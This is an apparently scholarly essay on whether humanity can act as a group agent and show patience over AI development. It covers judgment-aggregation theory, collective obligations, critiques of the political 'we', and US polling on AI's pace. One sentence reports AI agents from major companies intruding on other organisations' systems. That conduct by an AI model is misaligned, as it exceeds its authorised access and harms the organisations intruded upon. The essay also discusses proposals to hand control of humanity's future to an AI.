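The AI company that finished a system in March held it back until September. If a rival had released a similar system in April, or the testers had found a fault in June, the company's procedures would have produced some response. Engineers who wanted an earlier release went along with the board. The company could have promised a regulator in March that it would wait, and the regulator could have complained if the company broke its promise. A state has the same features on a larger scale, although most citizens never chose to join it and its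 ministries often work against one another.

The United Nations is the hardest of the four to classify. It has a charter, a staff and a budget, and its member states joined by treaty. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that the UN could bring claims in its own name. It can run a refugee camp or a vaccination campaign in very different conditions, which takes purposive flexibility. But any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a binding decision on peace and security, leaving the organisation with no decision to act on. It is therefore an agent for some purposes, but would probably hardly be one in a dispute between great powers about AI. Even a stronger United Nations would act in humanity's name without being humanity itself, because its members are states.

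Humanity has none of the five elements. It has no procedure for deciding what to do if an AI system turned out to be dangerous, and most people have no role in such a procedure to accept or refuse. If someone announced on humanity's behalf that it would stop training large models, and the training continued, humanity would not have broken a promise, because nobody had the authority to make one for it.

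### How consistent voters make an inconsistent group

Voting may not be enough to give humanity a voice, although Hobbes thought a majority could speak for a group as well as a single person could. Suppose three states agree to decide by majority what to do about a new AI system. State A thinks the system is dangerous and that they should therefore pause its development. State B agrees that the system is dangerous but thinks a pause is the wrong response to a dangerous system. State C thinks they should pause a dangerous system but that this one is safe.

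| | This system is dangerous | If it is dangerous, we should pause | We should pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State B | Yes | No | No |
| State C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each state is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, traces the modern discussion to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who described a similar problem in 1986 for a court of three judges. Two judges find that the defendant had a contractual duty not to do something, and a different two find that he did it. Only one judge accepts both points and finds him liable, so he wins if the judges vote on liability and loses if they vote on the two points separately. The three states would likewise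 pause if they voted only on the premises and carry on if they voted only on the conclusion.

A group's votes can even lead to a decision that every member opposes. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but two of the three accept each condition. If they followed the majority vote on each condition, they would make the sacrifice.

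Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that a group can't avoid the problem for long by voting only on what to do and leaving out everyone's reasons, because its earlier decisions will eventually imply an answer to a question it has yet to vote on. The three states might declare in January that the system is dangerous and in June that they will pause anything dangerous. When they vote on the pause in September, they must either follow their earlier declarations or contradict them.

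### The impossibility theorem and the ways around it

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group has *n* members, and each member *i* has a set of judgments *J*ᵢ. An aggregation rule is a function *F* that turns these into a set of judgments for the group, *J* = *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ). The theorem applies when the group has to judge at least two separate propositions, *p* and *q*, and a compound of them such as "*p* and *q*" or "if *p*, then *q*". No rule for two or more members can then meet all four of these conditions, as List states them:

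- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of individual judgments, provided each member's judgments are consistent and complete.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are also consistent and complete, so for every proposition it accepts either the proposition or its negation.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
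- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.

The votes of the three states show why. Two states accept that the system is dangerous, two accept that danger would call for a pause, and two accept that there should be no pause. Under systematicity and anonymity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to hold that the system is safe and that the states should pause, and to deny that danger would call for a pause. In the logic the theorem uses, this denial means that the system is dangerous and the states should not pause, which contradicts the other two judgments.

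To avoid this problem, a group has to give up at least one condition. It could drop anonymity and let State A decide everything, and the group's judgments would then be consistent because State A's are. Or it could drop completeness and accept only what all three states accept. But they agree on none of the three questions, so the group would have no view, and development would presumably continue in the meantime. Pettit rejects unanimity because such a group could not settle many of the questions that matter most.

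Universal domain is a more promising condition to relax. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that the difficulty disappears when the members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every proposition, those who accept it stand on one side and those who reject it on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the middle member, so its judgments are consistent if hers are. The three states cannot be lined up this way, because each is alone on one of the questions and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Long discussion might bring a group's judgments into such an order, but it may not.

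Pettit would give up systematicity. In his straw-vote procedure, members vote on each question as it arises and check the result against earlier votes. When they find a contradiction, they discuss which vote to overturn. The three states could agree to pause after all, decide that the system is not dangerous, or decide that danger is not reason enough to pause. Whichever they choose, the group will hold a view that most of its members had voted against, so Pettit concludes that the group has a mind of its own. If they cannot agree, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

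Because of the dilemma, a worldwide referendum would not make humanity an agent. Even if all adults voted on every question about AI, someone would still have to notice when the answers conflicted and have the authority to resolve the conflict. The dilemma does not rule out humanity ever becoming an agent, since courts and companies regularly get around it.

### Able but not obliged

Pettit's elements require a good deal of organisation. The philosopher Carol Rovane's account of group agency is less demanding. It requires a commitment to making the group's beliefs, preferences, hopes and fears consistent, but the group need not have succeeded yet, so even a badly divided body could be an agent. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, adopts Rovane's test and finds that humanity clearly fails it, as do "carbon emitters" and "participants in the global economy". She calls these non-agentive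 groups, meaning that their members are agents but the groups are not.

Collins thinks groups that are not agents can still do things. If Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, they can play a duet together, even if they have never met. A mob can storm a building that none of its members could storm alone. In her view, such a group can bring something about if each member can do her part in a pattern of behaviour that would reliably bring it about. Fifty philosophers at a conference are therefore unable to all hit the bull's-eye tonight, since at least one would probably miss even if they all aimed well. But humanity is able to have everyone who can touch their nose touch it at four o'clock next Tuesday. This won't happen, but only because people have no reason to do it. If aliens threatened to destroy the planet otherwise, nobody would doubt that humanity could do it.

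Collins defends talk of group abilities by arguing that a list of individual abilities leaves something out. The result depends on how people's actions fit together, and the group would keep its ability if some members could no longer contribute and others became able to. Her account suggests that humanity can stop developing a dangerous kind of AI, because the people who fund, build and supply such systems could each stop, and if they all did, development would reliably end. She values this feature of her account because it prevents people from claiming they can't act when they are only unwilling to.

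Yet Collins denies that humanity has an obligation to do any such thing. She argues that only something that can make decisions can have an obligation, and that groups that aren't agents can't make decisions. Suppose every person decided that humanity should halt climate change, each encouraged by the others. Collins would count several billion decisions, because each person has the final say over her own and no rule combines them into a decision by humanity. Likewise, if an argument on an internet forum persuaded everyone, they would still have made many separate decisions.

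Conditional promises are a harder case. If I say I'll go for a walk if you will, and you reply that you will too, our two statements together settle what both of us do. The philosopher David Velleman argued that we thereby settle it jointly. Collins replies that the exchange helps cause each person's walk, but that a cause of an action need not be a decision to perform it. Two drivers who each resolve to turn left if the other does have not made a decision as a pair.

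Collins bases her other premise, that obligations require the ability to decide, on the purpose of obligations. People make demands of adults, companies and states, but not of volcanoes, because adults, companies and states can decide to comply. If a voice from the sky ordered the world to halt climate change, no individual could treat the order as an instruction to her, because it goes far beyond anything she could decide to do. Collins also considers whether humanity might have the obligation but have an excuse for not meeting it. She answers that someone with an excuse usually owes something else instead, such as an apology or compensation, and a creature that cannot decide owes nothing of the kind.

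The claim that non-agentive groups cannot decide is less informative than it looks, because almost any procedure that let a group decide would make it an agent by Collins's definition. If humanity adopted a rule for turning votes into decisions, for example, Collins would say that it had committed to rational unity and become an agent. The main disagreement is about whether only a decision-maker can have obligations.

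### Obligations that fall on everyone

Bill Wringe thinks that a group can have obligations without being able to decide. He accepts that humanity is not an agent, but he wants to explain who has to act when people lack food and no particular government owes it to them. He answers that humanity as a whole bears the obligation as a last resort. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, he grants that an obligation must be addressed to someone who can deliberate, but says that this need not be whoever bears it. For example, young children at a theatre ought not to make a lot of noise, but their parents have to keep them quiet. When an obligation falls on humanity, it is addressed to individual people.

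The individuals need not then do the very thing that humanity ought to do. Wringe's example is Germany in 1945. Suppose that the German people had an obligation to hold members of the Nazi regime legally liable for their crimes, when no German state existed that could do it. No private citizen could do it either, but Germans could have had an obligation to organise themselves to create a state with a just legal system. Humanity does not already have to be an agent for individuals to make it into one, just as a company does not have to exist before individuals can form it.

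Wringe (2018), in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, disputes the argument that humanity cannot have obligations because only agents can act. He imagines a boat taking on water close to land. Some passengers can swim and others can't, and if the swimmers jump off, the crew can bring the rest ashore. No single swimmer can save the boat by jumping, and there is no time for a meeting. If the swimmers all stay aboard and the others drown, the swimmers can hardly say they were unable to help because they had not formed a collective agent.

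Wringe also rejects the suggestion that a group is able to do something only if its members know what part each must play. Under that test, anyone could free a group from its duty to try a workable solution to world hunger by persuading its members that the solution was hopeless. Such persuasion should not remove the duty, and the same seems true of a workable way to slow a dangerous technology.

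But humanity is not much like the swimmers in the boat, who can see the shore and one another, and who each know what jumping would achieve. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, thinks such differences determine whether people have a joint duty. In her example, five passers-by find a car crash. Two secure the road, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. None of them could have saved him alone. She says that although they are not a group agent, they had a joint duty to save him, which they held together the way two people dance together.

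A joint duty gives each person a duty to do her share unless she has good reason to believe that too few others will do theirs. If everyone refuses, then, everyone seems to have an excuse. Schwenkenbecher replies that each person must first try, within reason, to persuade the others, and that saying "I will if you will" is not enough. Two AI companies could both say that about a pause and go on waiting for each other. She borrows a solution from the philosopher Robert Goodin, in which each party also promises to act if the other has promised "I will if you will". Once both companies have made this second promise, both have to pause.

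But Schwenkenbecher denies that humanity has joint duties, because its members cannot agree on a common goal or judge whether the others will do their share, and so cannot act jointly. She presents this as true of the world as it is, which could change. Smaller groups may well be able to act jointly, and five companies or three states are much more like the passers-by than humanity is.

She also objects to Wringe's theatre example. Parents should teach their children to be considerate, she says, but nobody can have a duty that someone else do something. This overlooks that parents can at least take a noisy child outside, and Wringe asks for little more. Her objection is stronger against the idea that individuals must create a group agent and then make sure that it acts, because the group agent, once created, makes its own decisions, and no individual founder controls them.

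### Agency as a pattern of behaviour

The arguments so far have depended on how a group organises itself and makes decisions. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, look only at how a group behaves. They worry that many simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has. They propose to call a group a collective agent when we can predict what it does by treating it as rational and goal-directed.

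To make this precise, they compare two causal models. A detailed model contains every member's decisions, and a simpler one replaces the members with a single decision-maker. One mapping, τ, translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and another, ω, does the same for interventions, such as a tax that changes what members want. The simple model is faithful if both routes give the same result:

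P(τ(*V*) after intervention *y*) = P(*V*\* after intervention ω(*y*))

*V* stands for the variables of the detailed model and *V*\* for those of the simple one. The single decision-maker in the simple model must also respond rationally, which usually means choosing whatever gives the highest expected utility in the circumstances. Any behaviour maximises a constant utility function, so Jørgensen and colleagues count an agent as non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances.

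They tried the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who vote on how much their country pollutes. They changed citizens' preferences and tested whether a model of five rational countries could predict the new pollution levels better than a baseline that always predicted the original levels. When the median voter's preference won, the model's error was 0.142, against 1.248 for the baseline. Under a scheme in which voters pay for the effect of their votes on others, the error was 0.062, against 1.254. When a citizen drawn at random decided for each country, the model did worse than the baseline, with an error of 5.077 against 4.645. The usefulness of treating a country as an agent therefore depended heavily on the voting rule, though the poor result for random choice may partly reflect the difficulty of training the model in that case.

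Jørgensen and colleagues do not discuss humanity, but their formulas have a surprising implication for it. Each country *c* in the simple model has the utility *A*꜀*q*꜀ − *B*꜀*q*꜀² − *D*꜀*Q*², where *q*꜀ is its own pollution and *Q* is the world total. When every country does the best it can given what the others do, the total is

*Q* = ½ Σ(*A*꜀/*B*꜀) / (1 + Σ(*D*꜀/*B*꜀))

A single agent would choose exactly the same total *Q* if it were maximising α*Q* − *Q*² − δ*Q*², where α is the sum of the countries' *A*꜀/*B*꜀ and δ is the sum of their *D*꜀/*B*꜀. So judged only by total pollution, the five countries together count as a collective agent, although nobody in the simulation chooses the total.

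This agent would have a goal that none of the countries shares. If the countries are identical, it acts as though pollution did only a fifth of the total harm it does to them. With *A* = 10 and *B* = *D* = 1 in every country, total pollution is about 4.2, whereas a planner who counted all the harm would choose about 1.0.

Real countries do not have such tidy preferences, and it is an open question whether any single goal would predict how humanity handles AI. A model of rival companies and governments would probably predict more. Even if one goal did fit, humanity would be an agent only in a weak sense. The world of five countries reacts to a tax, but nobody could give it a reason to pollute less, and it could not promise to do so. Virtue involves acting well for good reasons, so this kind of agency is not enough for virtue.

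### Which virtues need a decision-maker

Patience is the easiest of the three qualities to imagine without a central decision-maker. If most people who work on AI were disposed to wait for safety tests when an early release was tempting, the Byerlys could call the group patient to some degree, even if nobody coordinated it. But this patience would be fragile, because anyone who expected others to rush would have less reason to wait. A pledge can give them assurance that others will wait, but humanity cannot make one as states and companies can. Having a central decision-maker does not guarantee patience either, since majority votes on whether to wait can be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent.

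Some flexibility needs no decision-maker. Milk prices, for example, adjust to a shortage without anyone deciding that they should. But flexibility as a virtue also means changing plans and rules when the evidence changes, and only someone with the authority to adopt a plan can replace it. The new plan must also fit the group's other decisions. If the three states learned that their system was safer than they had thought, they would have to reconsider the pause as well as their judgment about the danger.

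Practical wisdom depends on a decision-maker more than the other virtues do. When the three states find that their votes conflict, they must give something up, but they can't work out what by logic alone. They could adopt a rule of always following the votes on the premises, which would remove the contradiction and lead to a pause, even if the majority was wrong about the danger. A wise group would try to find out which judgment was mistaken, so it needs people who can examine the question and whose answer the rest will accept.

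If humanity needs a decision-maker and has none, individuals might have a duty to create one. Wringe thinks they can have such a duty, as his example of Germany shows. Schwenkenbecher allows a more limited duty, to try to form a group agent to solve the problem, and says that those best placed to start joint action have the most stringent duties. A head of government who could get the three states to negotiate would then have a much stronger duty than a voter, who might only have to support the attempt. Collins denies that humanity has any obligation of its own, but she accepts that each agent has obligations because of humanity's problems. All three could therefore agree that a government that could start such talks may be wrong not to.

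Nobody can have a duty to succeed alone. The new body need not include everyone, and an agreement among a few states might be enough to pause a system that only they can build. Wringe also leaves open whether it would be good for the whole world to organise itself as a single agent. The founders of any such body could not control its later decisions, but they could choose who votes, who may block a decision and what happens when its judgments conflict.

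## The case that "we" hides who decides

Bill Wringe's idea that a duty can fall on humanity as a whole would appeal to anyone who would rather not bear that duty alone. If humanity must learn patience, an executive who sets a release date is only one of some eight billion people who still have to learn it. Critics on the left objected to this use of "humanity" in the climate change debate years before it became common in discussions of AI.

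### The dispute over the Anthropocene

In 2000 Paul Crutzen and Eugene Stoermer proposed the name Anthropocene for a new geological epoch in which human activity is one of the main forces acting on the earth. Dipesh Chakrabarty (2009), in *The climate of history*, considered what this would mean for historians, who usually write about nations, classes and empires. People know from experience what it is like to belong to these groups, but "we humans never experience ourselves as a species", Chakrabarty wrote. A farmer experiences a drought but can only infer that she belongs to a species that helped to cause it. Chakrabarty nevertheless thought that people now change the planet as a species, though unintentionally.

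Chakrabarty himself raised the objection that blaming mankind seems to shield the people who profited, since burning coal and clearing forests belong to the history of Western industry and empire, and the poor emit very little carbon. He conceded most of this. He agreed that nothing in human nature made anyone switch from wood to coal, and he did not dispute that rich countries might owe more than poor ones. But he thought a history of capitalism leaves out what warming puts at risk. Farming became possible about ten thousand years ago because the ice age ended and temperatures settled in a range where grasses such as wheat and barley grow. Every economic system depends on that range, which none of them created. He added that there are "no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged", and mentioned fires in wealthy parts of California.

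Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, attacked the story that humanity gained power over the planet because it had evolved certain abilities, above all the control of fire. They argued that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going. Everyone's ancestors had fire, so fire cannot explain why only some people built economies on coal. They also called the species category "inimical to action", since if the trouble lies in what human beings are, there is nobody in particular to ask to stop. Other critics have suggested alternatives to the name "Anthropocene" that assign the blame more narrowly. *Not all Humans*, a paper on these critics, lists "Capitalocene", "Eurocene" and "Oliganthropocene" (roughly, the age of a few humans).

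The two sides are partly answering different questions. Malm and Hornborg ask who caused the damage, while Chakrabarty is more interested in what everyone stands to lose. In *Climate and Capital* (2014), he still wanted to tell the story of people's divided lives alongside their collective life as a species. But he was too quick to say that the rich have no lifeboats in the climate crisis. A rich Californian whose house burns down can usually buy another, while most farmers can't replace fields ruined by the sea.

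Chakrabarty's comparison between the fear of warming and the earlier fear of nuclear war matters more for AI. He noted that a nuclear war would have been a conscious decision by those in power, whereas nobody intended climate change. In this respect, training one of the most capable AI systems is more like starting a nuclear war than like contributing to climate change, because a few companies decide to do it and somebody approves the budget. So it is rather inaccurate to describe AI as something the species is doing, though that description is at least half true of climate change.

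### Guardians in a race

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, brought the complaint to AI in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* in December 2025. When AI executives say that we can't stop progress, O'Sullivan writes, they mean "you can't stop us". Executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI warn that superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task, could destroy humanity, yet they race to build it. O'Sullivan thinks the warnings help them do so. If the machine is that dangerous, responsible people had better build it first, and the executives present themselves as those people. Each company can then point to China or to a careless rival as a reason to hurry. Investors put in money because the machine seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. The forecast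 may then come true partly because people acted on it.

His best example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. A non-profit board controlled the company, which had started as a charity meant to make AI benefit humanity. If anyone at the company had the formal job of deciding on humanity's behalf, it was that board. The board tried to dismiss Altman over doubts about his candour. Many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main funder, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that the affair was only ever about profit, but the events don't establish that, since some employees may have believed the company was safer with Altman in charge. Whatever their motives, the outcome depended on the staff and one large investor.

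Parts of O'Sullivan's essay have dated. He treats dangerous AI as imaginary and worries that talk of it distracts people from surveillance and from warehouse workers managed by an algorithm. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that within a year AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems. Industry leaders had also called for a slower pace, which the Trump administration rejected. The leaders' request fits poorly with "you can't stop us". O'Sullivan's question about who decides still applies, because he holds that power over technology is a political choice whether or not superintelligence arrives. If the danger is real, the question is more pressing than he thought.

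### Whom the laboratories mean by "we"

In a 2025 blog post that O'Sullivan quotes, Altman wrote that "our mission is to ensure" that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". "Our" refers to OpenAI, and humanity's only role is to receive the benefit. Ensuring that people benefit doesn't require asking them, just as parents can ensure that a child goes to a good school without asking the child. Altman seems to know how this looks from outside. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) opens with his remark that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people "get to decide what happens to me".

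Dario Amodei of Anthropic used a wider "we" when he wrote in a January 2026 essay that powerful AI "will test who we are as a species". Humanity did not choose this test, and companies like his largely determine when it starts. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The "we" in that title must refer to a much smaller group, since most people do not train AI systems and have no AI development of their own to slow.

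The word "we" can change its meaning within a single conversation. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) begins with a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He told her that "once we achieve superintelligence, which we cannot stop at this point", he saw no alternative to permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He preferred this to his greatest fear, that "we might all die". The "we" who achieve superintelligence are this man, his colleagues and their competitors, while the "we" who might die includes everyone.

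It is harder to say who "cannot stop". If he meant humanity, he was probably wrong, at least on Stephanie Collins's account of what groups can do. If he meant himself, he was right, since somebody else would take over his job, but that doesn't affect what his employer or his government could do. Teslo thought he sounded as if someone else had already settled the question, though he was in a better position to settle it than almost anyone alive.

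One conversation is weak evidence about an industry, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. She calls the wish to give an AI control over humanity's future "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports her estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety support it. Amodei has publicly rejected the idea, but Williams is not convinced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan.

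The blogger Scott Alexander is more open to letting an AI choose humanity's direction. In a passage that Teslo quotes, he would let a godlike AI do so once we had determined "to our own satisfaction" that its aims were good. He presumably means people in general by "we", but in practice the engineers who ran the tests would probably make that judgment.

Some laboratory staff don't use "we" to mean all of humanity. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and expects AI to leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," he said. This anger did not worry him because, he said, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." The answer is chilling, but Lin did name the people responsible, and his "we" includes only them.

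### What people tell pollsters about the pace

If a few people decide for everyone, it matters whether the rest would have made the same decision. US pollsters have often asked about the speed of AI. The table includes the five 2026 polls that Hendrix collected, along with Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and an earlier Axios Harris poll, which AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) summarised.

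| Poll | US sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | 2,123 adults | How companies should create AI | 77% slowly, to "get it right the first time" |
| Fox News, 23–26 January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | Pace at which the use of AI is moving | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | Adults | Pace at which AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
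| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What AI companies should do about the speed of research | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% move faster |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Pace at which AI is developing | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
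| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October 2026 | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

Poll results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. CBS and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart, but the share of respondents who wanted companies to stop or slow down was 22 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll, probably because its question gave them a reason to want this. Even so, a majority in every poll wanted a slower pace, and in 2026 no more than 8 per cent wanted a faster one. Democrats were warier than Republicans, but at least half of Republicans wanted a slower pace in three of the four 2026 polls that reported results by party. The exception was the CBS poll.

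In September President Trump gave the government's reason for going ahead with AI, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States was ahead of China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

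Americans also dislike much of what the companies would call success. Teslo reports a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 people, chosen to be representative of American adults, in which 65 per cent opposed a world without work, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 58 per cent said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When it asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, AI companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies. Most respondents still expected someone to build superhuman AI. O'Sullivan would call that learned helplessness, but it could also be a realistic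 forecast.

There is clearly a gap, then, but it is easy to overstate. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Half said AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last among the 13 issues they said they cared about, so a politician who ignores such opinions may not lose many votes. The answers also don't show that the public is patient, because none of the questions in the table mentions anything respondents would have to give up. In the AP-NORC poll, most adults also thought growing the economy was highly important.

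All these polls are also American, and only about one person in twenty-five lives in the United States. In 34 of 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Western countries were among the more worried (Diego-Rosell 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Another survey of 37 countries found pessimism about jobs and inequality (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). These results don't show what the world thinks about the pace of AI, because people can like AI and still want it to arrive more slowly. But treating the American majority as "the public" repeats the mistake that the critics find in "we".

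### Those affected and those who decide

In Wringe's example of a leaking boat, "we are in danger" is true of everyone aboard, but "we should jump" is advice only for the passengers who can swim, since only they have a choice to make. Decisions about AI could also change the lives of far more people than those who decide, meaning the people who could have changed the outcome by choosing differently. Millions of chatbot users contribute to the demand for AI, but no single user determines how fast AI develops.

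The political objection is right about "we decide", but it doesn't apply to "we are in danger". Chakrabarty made a similar point when he wrote of a universal that "arises from a shared sense of a catastrophe" and calls for a global approach to politics "without the myth of a global identity". People can have the same reason to complain without having a common character or a share of the blame.

Who this "we" includes depends on the danger. The word is most accurate if an AI kills everyone, which is the very risk that O'Sullivan accuses companies of exploiting. If AI takes people's jobs, it will affect people differently. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. The change would affect both him and the owner of the trucks, but the owner might get rich from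 it, so it would be misleading to tell them that "we" face a difficult transition.

The man who told Teslo that we might all die included himself in that "we". The people who decide about AI are already among those affected by it, so giving them a greater stake in the outcome might not change much. Many of them continue because they expect their rivals to continue. For the people who decide to be the same as the people affected, everyone else affected would need a say.

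O'Sullivan suggests citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses such as facial recognition, public or cooperative ownership of computing power, a duty on developers to demonstrate safety before release, and international limits on the most dangerous research. He argues that citizens can judge such matters without knowing how to train a neural network, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

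His proposals work best on a small scale. If an assembly decides whether a town's police may use facial recognition, the people who decide and the people affected mostly live in the same town. A duty to demonstrate safety could cover more people, because a company would have to persuade a regulator before exposing them to a danger, though they would not get a vote on each new system. The regulator would still answer to one country's government. Under a treaty among the few states where the leading companies work, most of the people affected would live in countries that had not signed, and future generations could not take part. Arias Maldonado (2019), in *Humanity as a political subject in the Anthropocene*, asks whether humanity functions as a political category and, if not, whether anyone can make it one.

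Even giving everyone a say would not guarantee patience. Given Gallup's results, a worldwide vote might well produce less support for slowing down than an American one. AI may make it easier to collect the views of billions of people, but somebody would still need the authority to act on them, and the people affected would need some way to remove whoever ignored them. Americans who want slower development can at least vote against politicians who oppose it, but Brazilians with just as much at stake have no vote in US elections.

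## Whether good people or good institutions must do the work

Letting everyone affected by AI vote on its pace would make the decision fairer, but it would make it wiser only if the voters were wiser than the executives. One remedy might be to improve people's characters, so that whoever decides is more likely to be patient. Another is to build institutions that make people behave carefully whatever their characters. Von Neumann's essay partly supports both, since he asked for human qualities but also expected new political forms.

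### Vallor's technomoral virtues

The philosopher Shannon Vallor made a detailed case for character in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). According to Santa Clara University's *Virtue ethics on the cusp of virtual reality*, she starts by asking what sort of people will cope well with emerging technology. She asks about people rather than rules or outcomes because of what she calls "acute technosocial opacity". Nobody can predict what a new technology will do once millions of people use it and combine it with others, so calculating consequences or following fixed rules gives little guidance. According to the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she concludes that nothing can replace practical wisdom and that as many people as possible should develop it. Von Neumann had a similar reason for trusting daily judgment over recipes.

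Vallor lists twelve "technomoral" virtues: technomoral wisdom, justice, courage, honesty, humility, self-control, magnanimity, perspective, flexibility, civility, care and empathy. Flexibility is also on von Neumann's list, and Vallor treats patience as closely related to it. She regards her list as provisional, according to *Shannon Vallor's "technomoral virtues"*. The Notre Dame reviewer would add resolve, which means keeping one's moral outlook among people who see things differently. This addition is sensible because a company that was only flexible might drop a safety commitment as soon as a competitor did.

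People acquire these virtues through seven kinds of practice, which Vallor finds in the Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist traditions alike. For example, an engineer at an AI company reports small faults until doing so no longer takes effort (moral habituation), and she learns what she owes to testers and users as well as to her manager (relational understanding). Every month she reviews the warnings she dismissed (self-examination) and chooses a failing to work on (self-direction). In time she notices a worrying test result before anyone points it out (moral attention) and can judge whether it justifies a delay (prudential judgment). Finally, she comes to care about people she will never meet (extension of moral concern). Vallor considers this last practice the hardest to cultivate, and mentions a Buddhist meditation in which people imagine exchanging themselves with others.

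Vallor thinks the ethic has to be global because climate change, new pathogens and threats to peace require countries to deliberate together. The reviewer agrees about the need but doubts that the world will settle on one set of virtues. Christians, Muslims, liberals and Marxists have each tried to unite humanity around shared principles, in a contest that has lasted centuries. People also learn virtue by imitating those they trust, and a community divided by industrialisation and migration finds it harder to agree on whom to imitate. The reviewer thinks a common moral vocabulary is a more realistic aim, or perhaps a shared ethic within a "global subculture". The few thousand people who build the most capable AI systems might be such a subculture, which would make Vallor's task much smaller.

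Another reviewer, on the blog A Future Worth Thinking About, objects that Vallor leaves out political and economic resistance from people who have an interest in keeping others from becoming more thoughtful. A manager may also overrule an engineer who has all twelve virtues. Vallor (2024) does recognize at least one such pressure in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, which argues that talk of "superhuman" AI leads people to value their own agency less. People have less reason to train their own judgment if they expect a machine's to be better.

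### A moral psychology made for small groups

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that training will be enough. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human moral psychology evolved when people lived in small groups, had simple tools, and could affect only their neighbours and the near future. Most people therefore care mainly about family and friends, give too little weight to distant harms, and do not feel a hundred deaths as a hundred times worse than one. They also feel less responsible for harm that they merely allow or that many others contribute to.

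These attitudes did limited damage when people had only spears. But Persson and Savulescu point out that it is much easier to harm people than to help them. Almost any driver could kill several pedestrians in seconds, while few will ever have the chance to save as many. As technology increases everyone's power, a small number of people may become able to make worthwhile life on earth permanently impossible. Persson and Savulescu do not expect democratic governments alone to correct the problem, because voters have the same biases.

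They recommend moral education and research into drugs or genetic changes that might strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They call these interventions moral bioenhancement and admit that nobody yet knows how to carry them out safely. One of their candidates, the hormone oxytocin, seems to increase trust mainly within a person's own group, which could make a worldwide problem worse.

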